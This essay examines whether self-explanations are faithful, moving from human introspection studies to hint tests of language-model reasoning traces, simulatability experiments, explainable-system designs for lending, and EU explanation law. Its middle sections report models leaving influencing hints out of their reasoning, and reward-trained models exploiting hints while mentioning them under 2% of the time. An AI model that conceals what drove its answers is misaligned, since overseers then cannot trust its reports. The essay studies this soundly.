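Reaching a good decision, knowing what produced it and saying so are three different abilities. A tired loan officer may be right to refuse an application but not realise that her tiredness influenced her, or she may realise it and choose not to mention it. In both cases her letter would cite only the applicant's income, so an unfaithful explanation doesn't by itself show which ability was missing.

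### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists have studied this problem in people for decades. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave the position of the stockings as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have had an effect, virtually all denied it.

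Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their decisions by judging what would plausibly cause such a decision, not by remembering how they made it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may only have asked why people enjoy parties, then checked that their worst enemies weren't there. The explanation can still be true, because common beliefs about causes are sometimes true.

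If this is right, outsiders who share those beliefs should do just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application for a post at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the candidate was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated the candidate and reported how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other participants, who hadn't read the application, guessed how much each detail would affect such ratings. The table shows the correlations:

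| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. An accurate report therefore shows that people know their own reasons only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

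These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asked about the causes of a mental process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed better. Introspection may therefore be accurate about the process, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know what a decision depended on.

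More recent research has found that people report on their own choices more accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the traffic nearby. The researchers inferred from each person's choices how much weight they had given each attribute, then compared this with the person's own report. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers saw all of a person's choices and earned more money if they were accurate, but their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that others can't work out by watching them.

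The results probably differ because the people choosing a home had all nine attributes in front of them and were told to pay attention to how they chose, whereas the shoppers had no reason to think about position.

Morris and colleagues also measured participants' reasoning ability, which didn't reliably predict how accurately they described their choices. Each person's accuracy score came from only nine attributes, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of a strong one.

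Feeling able to explain something is also a poor guide to how well one understands it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for mechanisms than for facts or procedures, and both experts and novices have it.

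### Hints that models leave out

Language models can make much the same mistake as the shoppers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their step-by-step explanations, the models never mentioned the position and argued for whichever answer they had chosen.

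Those models are now old, and developers have since trained models to write long reasoning traces before they answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, tested two of these with six kinds of hint, such as a statement in the prompt that the answer was C. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

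*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. A model's training method and family predicted this share better than its size did. Young also mentions a comparison, limited to one kind of hint, in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. Learning to reason at length may therefore help, but reasoning models still differ widely in how faithful they are.

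Some of the omissions seem to occur even though the model has the relevant information. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young's conclusion that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it may be too strong, because a trace can contain the keywords without the model having registered that the hint changed its answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the trace. Still, a user who saw only the answer would often have missed information that the model had already written down.

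DeepSeek-R1 provides further evidence that disclosure depends on more than reasoning ability. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The same model was solving the same kind of puzzle, so a difference in general reasoning ability can't explain the gap. Training can also teach a model to use information without mentioning it. When Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

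Models also leave out influences other than hints. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models don't acknowledge the influence of reasoning already in their own traces.

### What a self-explanation can draw on

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these accounts aren't really explanations, however accurate they sound. He calls them "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. His argument is roughly this:

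1. A language model produces its answer by predicting one word after another.
2. If someone asks for an explanation, the model predicts more words in the same way.
3. While doing so, it has no access to facts about how it produced the answer, such as which internal features were active.
4. So the explanation can't reflect how it produced the answer.

The third step is the doubtful one. In the usual design, a model writing new words can draw on both the earlier words and stored results of the calculations it made for them. It may not use those results well, but that can be tested. Li and colleagues trained models to describe their own internal features, and their experiments also suggest that there is no general barrier.

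Sarkar accepts the output of methods such as LIME as real explanations, unlike self-explanations, because it has a concrete connection to the model's behaviour. But LIME's connection comes only from testing altered inputs, and a self-explanation could have the same kind of support if someone checked it against the model's behaviour on other inputs. Sarkar is right that a self-explanation alone doesn't provide this support. He still thinks self-explanations can help people question and evaluate an answer.

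Barez and colleagues (2025) make a more moderate claim about reasoning traces. They accept that a trace can be faithful without describing every calculation, but it has to include all the important causes of the answer, and the answer has to depend on the steps in the trace. They conclude that nobody should rely on a trace as an explanation without checking it.

When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it partly used stored patterns, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right, and the school method would have worked, but the description left out the stored patterns. The model probably learned to add and to describe addition from different evidence, since people who write about arithmetic explain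 the school method.

In another example, a model works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the longest side is 16 cm, then uses 13 cm in the sum without comment and gets the correct total of 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so something the trace doesn't mention must have corrected the mistake.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research which found that traces tend to be faithful when a model couldn't do the task without them. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that traces may be less faithful in larger models. A likely reason is that larger models can solve more problems without writing anything down. If so, better reasoning could make traces less informative about easy questions while leaving them useful for hard ones.

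### Doubts about the hint tests

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that tests with hints confuse an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. The researchers gave three small models hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention it. But many of these traces passed other tests, such as making the model forget one of the steps and seeing whether its answer changed. In some models, more than half passed.

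They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the trace. The professor's opinion might lead the model to look for arguments in favour of B, and those arguments might then lead it to choose B. The trace is then more than a rationalisation, because its arguments affected the answer, but it still omits part of the cause. Similarly, if a manager tells a loan officer to find a reason to refuse someone and she finds a real problem with the application, a letter that mentions only the problem leaves out the manager's instruction, which is what the applicant would most want to know.

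Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many traces for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, though it stayed below 50% for the other two models. With hints that they hid in the formatting, more traces made little difference. They take the rise as a sign that many traces are only incomplete. The measure is generous, though. If a model mentions a hint in a share p of its traces, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions it is

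1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1 and k = 16, this comes to about 81%. A model could therefore do well on this measure while leaving the hint out of nine in ten traces, and a user normally sees only one trace.

Another objection is that hint tests stop working as models improve. They count only the cases in which a hint changes the answer, so a model that ignores hints leaves nothing to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem, and quotes Anthropic's admission, in a 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. Hints still influenced 10,276 answers in Young's study, or about 29% of the runs that included one. But hint tests are a poor way to compare good reasoners with bad ones, because good reasoners are harder to mislead.

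### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents a test that doesn't require fooling the model. It relies on the idea that a faithful explanation should help people to predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same data. In most of the data sets, it differs in no more than two features.
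3. Another model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the similar case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's real answer.

They call the result the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

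For example, if explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they achieve 10 of the 30 available percentage points, so the gain is 33%. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean that they lowered accuracy.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets, which covered subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped:

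| Family | Models, from smallest or least capable | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

The numbers with a B are billions of parameters. Very small models explained themselves badly, and in the Qwen family the gain rose with every increase in size. But above a fairly modest level of capability, more capable models had no consistent advantage. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest gain.

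The results also show that a model can answer more accurately without explaining its answers better. On the six data sets with known correct answers, Gemma 3 4B was right about 53% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 about 66%, yet Gemma's explanations had the higher gain. The comparison slightly favors Gemma, because Opus was easier to predict without an explanation. But with explanations, the predictors were about 81% accurate for both models, so Opus was still not noticeably more predictable than Gemma.

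The researchers varied how much two models reasoned before answering, and found a small improvement with more reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no clear trend for GPT-5.2. Longer reasoning traces weren't associated with more helpful explanations. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the traces, which were more than five times as long. The models may pick out the important features only when asked to, or the predictors may have had trouble finding those features in the longer text.

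By contrast, more reasoning sharply raised scores when Arunkumar V's models explained refusals under a written policy. Reasoning probably helped those models work out what followed from the policy. A model explaining its own judgement about a patient has no policy to work from, so it can reason carefully about heart disease without gaining any more information about how it decided. The two experiments used different models, tasks and scores, so this is only a likely explanation of the difference.

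The gain also depends on the predictor. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two best predictors, were right more than three quarters of the time without any explanation, and explanations reduced their errors by about a quarter. Explanations reduced the errors of Qwen3-32B, the weakest predictor, by about a third. Without explanations, all five predictors overestimated how often the answer would change, and correcting this bias accounted for some of the gain.

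The researchers ran these tests in January 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. The questions were also short and needed little reasoning, so a harder task might separate good reasoners from bad ones more clearly.

### Explanations that mislead

Even when explanations help on average, some can be badly wrong. The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B. For the eight larger models whose rates the paper lists, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 8.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of those predictions might have been wrong without the explanation too, so the figures don't show how often the explanation caused the error.

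The clearest example is a version of the trolley problem. A self-driving car has lost its brakes. If it goes straight on, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside, and if it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to go straight on. They explained that, with equal numbers of deaths, the car shouldn't actively swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, so that going straight on would kill the women, both models chose to swerve.

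Both times, the models chose the option that killed the men. If they had followed the principle they gave, they would have gone straight on in both cases. Their reasoning about the dilemma was respectable, but it didn't describe how they chose. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part in this example.

Explanations generally helped least on the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For all four Gemma models, explanations made predictions about moral choices less accurate. The evidence that models hide their biases was weak. In the income data, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex and age made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

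Some of the errors occur because models answer inconsistently, and no explanation can make random answers predictable. To measure this effect, the researchers asked two models the same questions many times. Even with this inconsistency, perfect predictions would have given a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual gains were about 35%.

### How much is self-knowledge

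Nisbett and Wilson's standard also applies to these results. A model's explanations show that it knows something about itself only if they are better than an outsider's. Binder and colleagues had used a similar standard in *Looking Inward* (2025), a study of introspection in language models. They reasoned that a model with privileged access to itself should do better than an outside model that has only the first model's inputs and outputs, even if the outside model is stronger.

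*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The researchers used the three strongest models from each family, or both of the Gemini models:

| Family | Gain from own explanations (%) | Gain from other families' explanations (%) | Others' gain as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91% |
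| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92% |

In every family, self-explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other families did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the other families' explanations produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, even though each had been written to explain its own model's matching answer. So most of what the predictors learned was the reason any capable model would give for that answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves in much the same way. An outside model that studied hundreds of the other model's answers might narrow the gap further, or even explain that model better than it explains itself.

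The remaining tenth can still matter. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation gave most weight to how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's emphasised her low pay for her age and education. In the similar case, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors anticipated these answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the researchers swapped the explanations.

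A model could have an advantage like this without observing its own calculations. If GPT-5.2 generally associates short service with leaving, that association could shape both its prediction and its explanation, even with no direct connection between the two. Rereading a reasoning trace can't be the only source of the advantage, because the Gemma models also had it and don't write a trace. The difference between these accounts matters little if you only want to predict the model, but it matters more when the explanation concerns something unusual about a particular decision, such as a hint in the prompt, because general associations wouldn't reveal that.

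Training may do more than size to improve self-explanations. The researchers compared published versions of the Olmo 3 models from different stages of training. The gain stayed flat or fell while the models were learning to predict text, then rose as they learned to follow instructions and solve problems. In the larger model that learned to reason at length, the gain peaked at 34.3% after a final stage of practice on tasks such as maths and coding. This is some evidence that training in reasoning improves self-explanations, but it comes from one family of models, and the gain had already risen during earlier stages that taught the models to behave like assistants.

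## What this means for the design of explainable systems

Designers of explainable systems don't need to find a single explainer that is always right. They can choose which part of the system does the reasoning, and add a check where that part is likely to go wrong. The table compares five designs:

| Design | Where the reasoning happens | What can go wrong | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that people can read | In the reader | The reader overlooks a condition | Rerun the model with different details |
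| A system that displays its inference steps | In the deciding system | The display omits steps or includes steps the system didn't use | Change a step and see whether the decision changes |
| An algorithm whose results a language model puts into words | In the algorithm's designers, and in the language model that interprets the question | The language model requests the wrong calculation | Record the request, and rerun the deciding system |
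| A logic engine that answers questions | In the engine | The engine works from an inaccurate copy of the system | Test its answers on the original |
| A model trained to describe itself | In the model | The model learned from wrong descriptions | Change what the description cites and rerun the model |

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that when the stakes are high, organisations should use models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong about some of the decisions. She also argues that readable models are often about as accurate as black boxes for data in tables with meaningful features, such as income and debt.

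In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, describe readable models as ones whose logic is explicit and simple enough for a person to follow. They prefer them where feasible, but accept that many modern systems, including language models, have no known readable version. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for a lender whose model uses a few dozen features, but it doesn't help one that uses a language model to read applicants' letters.

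A readable model can't misrepresent the system, because it is the system, but its readers can still make mistakes. For example, an applicant who fails a bank's rule on both income and debt might notice only the debt limit. Rerunning the rule with a lower debt would reveal the mistake, because the application would still be rejected.

A system that displays its inference steps is easier to follow because it shows only the steps that applied to one case. MYCIN and the robots that looked for Danny's keys both did this. A language model's reasoning trace looks similar, but the model may not follow the steps it writes, as when one wrote 16 cm for the side of a triangle and then used 13 cm. Designers can test whether a system uses a step by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. A rule deleted from MYCIN would no longer affect its conclusions, whereas a language model may give the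 same answer after losing a step that looked essential.

### Calculations that a language model puts into words

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues presented in 2023, lets people ask about a model's predictions in ordinary language. A language model translates each question into a command, and a program carries it out, for example by running LIME or by changing a feature and rerunning the prediction. The program then puts the result into a prepared sentence. The language model only has to work out what the user wants to know, not the reason for the prediction.

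More recent proposals give the language model other jobs, such as choosing between specialised tools (as Vlases and Morrison's router does) or writing up the tools' results. Geng and colleagues' test suggests that repeating a result accurately is easy compared with the rest of the work.

Interpreting the question is harder. Suppose the applicant who earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and has no guarantor asks, "Would it help to pay off my debt?" The language model should rerun the bank's rule with a debt of zero, which still leads to a refusal. But it might request the importance of debt from LIME instead. If LIME counts all combinations of features equally, it correctly gives low debt a weight of 0.25, which is the average effect across those combinations. The model might then answer, "Yes, debt has a moderate effect on approval," although the applicant asked about their own case.

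The bank could record the command along with each answer, so its developers can look for mismatches. It could also make the program rerun the rule whenever an answer implies that a change would help. Either way, someone at the bank has to realise that explanations need checking. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. On another question, 23.5% said they either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. More had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) than because it had rigorous research behind it (29.4%). The survey was small, but it suggests that a language model could easily end up giving fluent descriptions of results that nobody has tested.

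### A logic engine that answers questions

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that answers questions about decision trees. It turns each path through a tree into a set of linear constraints, such as income ≥ 40,000 and debt < 10,000. Users can add their own constraints, leave some features unspecified and ask for the smallest change that would lead to a different decision. The answers are also sets of constraints, so users can build further questions on them.

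In one example, a decision tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the amount added by a heater is between 0 and 100°C. Most explanation tools need both numbers to produce an explanation. Given only a room temperature of −10°C, REASONX can calculate that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

This ability could help an applicant to make realistic plans. The blind search suggested an income of £40,000 to someone who would have to borrow £6,000 for a training course to earn that much. Suppose the applicant adds the constraint that every extra £1,000 of income costs £600 in new debt:

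debt = 5,000 + 0.6 × (income − 30,000)

Their debt would reach the £10,000 limit at an income of about £38,300, before they earned enough for approval. No income satisfies all the constraints, so REASONX can prove that this plan will fail unless they find a guarantor.

However, the proof applies only to the tree. If the bank uses a neural network, someone first has to fit a tree to the network's decisions, and State and colleagues have to assume the two agree closely. Suppose the network behaves exactly like the bank's rule, and the tree learns from old applications. Of the 600 applicants who earned less than £40,000, only 12 had a guarantor. The tree ignores guarantors and predicts that the bank will refuse everyone who earns less than £40,000, which is right for 588 of the 600, or 98%.

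From this tree, REASONX would deduce that an income below £40,000 guarantees refusal. An applicant whose sister had offered to be a guarantor might then give up on a loan that the bank would have approved. The engine made no mistake in its reasoning, but the tree, despite its 98% agreement, is wrong about exactly the people who could benefit from knowing about guarantors. Rudin's argument predicts this problem, which would disappear if the bank used the tree itself to make its decisions.

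### Models trained to explain

A bank that uses a language model to assess loans could train the model to explain its decisions, much as Li and colleagues trained models to describe their internal features. But the model would probably learn the mistakes of whatever method produced the explanations it was trained on.

Picard, Mualla and Gechter, in *Explaining in Natural Language*, propose training a separate language model to imitate the target system. They would adapt the method behind DeepSeek-R1, which rewards a model for correct answers and for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format. In their version, an answer would count as correct if it matched the target system's decision, even if that decision was bad. If the training succeeded, the language model would make the same decisions as the target, and people could read its reasoning as an explanation.

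Picard and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate a flawed system may learn and reveal that system's flawed logic. But the model is rewarded for its answer, whether or not its reasoning matches the system's. For the applicant who owes £5,000, the language model could write that people with debts often miss repayments, answer "refuse" and receive the full reward. Training on many applications would discourage arguments that give wrong answers for other applicants, but the model could still reach the same decisions as the system through quite different reasoning.

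Picard and colleagues plan to test their method by explaining the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that analyses millions of positions. A language model might learn to choose the same moves by recognising patterns, as strong human players often do. Its explanation of why a knight belongs on a certain square could then be excellent chess advice but a false account of how Stockfish chose the move. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain the original model, and their paper describes the method without testing it. Of these designs, theirs requires the most reasoning from the explainer, but the only link between the explanation and the original model is that the explainer gives the same answers.

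### Finding an explanation and checking it

Each false explanation in these examples contains claims that the bank could test by rerunning its own system. Some kinds of claim take more work to test than others.

To check whether a certain change would have reversed the refusal, someone can make that change in the applicant's file and run the system once. The result is equally valid whether the suggestion came from an expert, a language model or a random guess.

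The claim that certain features guarantee refusal is harder to check, because it covers everyone who matches the applicant on those features, and testing some of them can refute it but not confirm it. Suppose the bank tests the false claim that everyone who earns less than £40,000 will be refused. The only counterexamples are the 2% of low-income applicants with a guarantor. If the bank runs its system on 50 low-income applications chosen at random, the chance that it finds no counterexample is about

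0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

With 150 applications, the chance is still about 5%. To be certain, the bank needs a proof about its actual system.

A weak reasoner can therefore suggest changes safely if a checker tests them. Suppose only one in five of a small language model's suggestions would reverse the refusal. If it makes ten independent suggestions, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The checker discards the failures, so the applicant sees only changes that work. A better reasoner would find a working change more often and in fewer attempts, but the suggestions that passed the check would be no more accurate.

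A single run doesn't show that a change is the smallest possible, or a sensible thing to recommend. "Earn £200,000" would pass the check, for example. A program could find a smaller increase by trying the income halfway between £30,000 and £200,000, then repeatedly halving the range that must contain the threshold. If a higher income never counts against anyone, eight runs are enough to find the £40,000 threshold to within £1,000. But it takes a proof to show that no change to the debt alone would have worked, because that is a claim about every possible debt.

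The checker also has to use the version of the system that made the decision. If that system is a language model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question, the checker has to run it several times and can only estimate how likely the change is to work. Rerunning the system can't settle claims about reasons, such as whether the bank refused the loan to protect itself or the applicant.

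### When several methods agree

When nobody can check an explanation directly, another option is to generate explanations with several methods and see whether they agree. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) starts from the biologist Richard Levins's remark that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If methods with different weaknesses all give the same explanation, that explanation is less likely to be a side effect of any one method.

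They define agreement between two explanations of the same decision z as

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε.

X(z) and X̂(z) are the explanations from the two methods, φ converts the second into the same form as the first, d measures how different they are, and ε is the largest difference that counts as agreement. Both methods must also be used to answer the same question. Schuster and Boge cite research in which LIME and SHAP explanations rarely agreed.

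Even when all the methods agree, they can all be wrong. For example, SHAP and LIME both gave some weight to the first applicant's low debt, although it was irrelevant to the refusal. Both methods use the outcomes for other combinations of features, so their mistakes aren't independent.

Schuster and Boge therefore think each method should first pass a test by itself, by giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Several methods that produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network, have failed this test. In one experiment, most maps looked very similar whether the researchers used a trained network or an untrained one with random settings. These maps can't have revealed much about what the trained network had learned, however well they agreed with each other. In another experiment,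 shifting the input data by a constant amount made several kinds of map wrong, even though the network's predictions stayed the same. Rudin has also shown nearly identical maps for two completely different predictions about one image.

The loan example shows that the test catches some mistakes but not others. If LIME counts all combinations equally, it fails the test because it gives the same weights to every applicant, including those the bank approves. SHAP distinguishes between the two applicants, giving the first one's debt of £5,000 a score of about +0.08 and the second one's debt of £12,000 a score of about −0.08. But the first applicant's debt made no difference to the decision, and the test does not catch this mistake. Schuster and Boge treat their tests as necessary for trusting an explanation, not as proof that it is correct, and they leave the question of how often explanations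 that pass are right to future experiments.

They also argue that consistency is generally the only way to make explanations more trustworthy, because there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. That is too pessimistic for claims that a particular change would alter the decision, because those can be tested on the system itself. If LIME, SHAP and three language models all implied that paying off £5,000 would get the applicant a loan, one run of the bank's system could show that all five were wrong.

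### Who has a duty to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice clarified this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. The Court's press release reports that an Austrian court had already found that the agency broke the law by giving her neither meaningful information nor a sufficient reason why it couldn't.

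The EU Court of Justice held that the organisation responsible for the data must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz-notizen. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, notes that it must also let people understand which of their data the organisation used. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the organisation doesn't have to disclose the algorithm itself, and a dispute over trade secrets can go to closed proceedings.

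The words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible account of how lenders usually decide would not be enough. The Court of Justice also accepted that it may be enough to tell someone how far a change in the data would have changed the result. This helps designers because an organisation can check such a claim by rerunning its system.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems have a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, so a bank would have to explain refusing credit even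 if another company had built the system. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

For now, Article 86 probably doesn't help refused loan applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the article unchanged, but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the AI systems used to assess these applicants as high-risk. A European Commission presentation, included in the General Secretariat of the Council's *Omnibus VII* (2025), explained that with such a delay Article 86 could already apply, but would have no practical effect while no system counted as high-risk. The presentation came before the final regulation, but its conclusion should still hold because the regulation postpones the same rules. In the meantime, applicants can rely on the GDPR where its conditions are met.

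Both laws place the duty on an organisation, and neither requires the explanation to come from the system that made the decision. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues for a strong duty of this kind, under which organisations that automate decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities would have to show that they can explain and justify those decisions. Maclure draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires people who exercise power over others to justify it with reasons those others could accept.

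Human minds are opaque too, but Maclure argues that this does not make it unfair to expect more of machines, because comparing a neural network with a single mind ignores the institutions in which people reason. A loan officer may be unaware that tiredness influenced her, but a colleague can question her decision, a manager can compare it with the bank's policy and the applicant can complain. Maclure therefore thinks that institutions can provide explanations as well as algorithms can, and often more reliably. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* similarly questions why a reason has to come from the decision-maker if people can find it by examining the norms and practices around the decision.

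Critics of Maclure's requirement argue that it could exclude useful systems. A medical system might perform very well in rigorous tests even though nobody can explain its individual recommendations, and an expert body could decide whether to offer it to patients. That argument is more persuasive for low-risk medical uses than for loans, where an applicant wants to know how to get a different answer. Maclure's requirement would prevent a bank from using a network to decide who gets a loan if its staff can't find out why the network refused someone, even by rerunning it and examining how it works.
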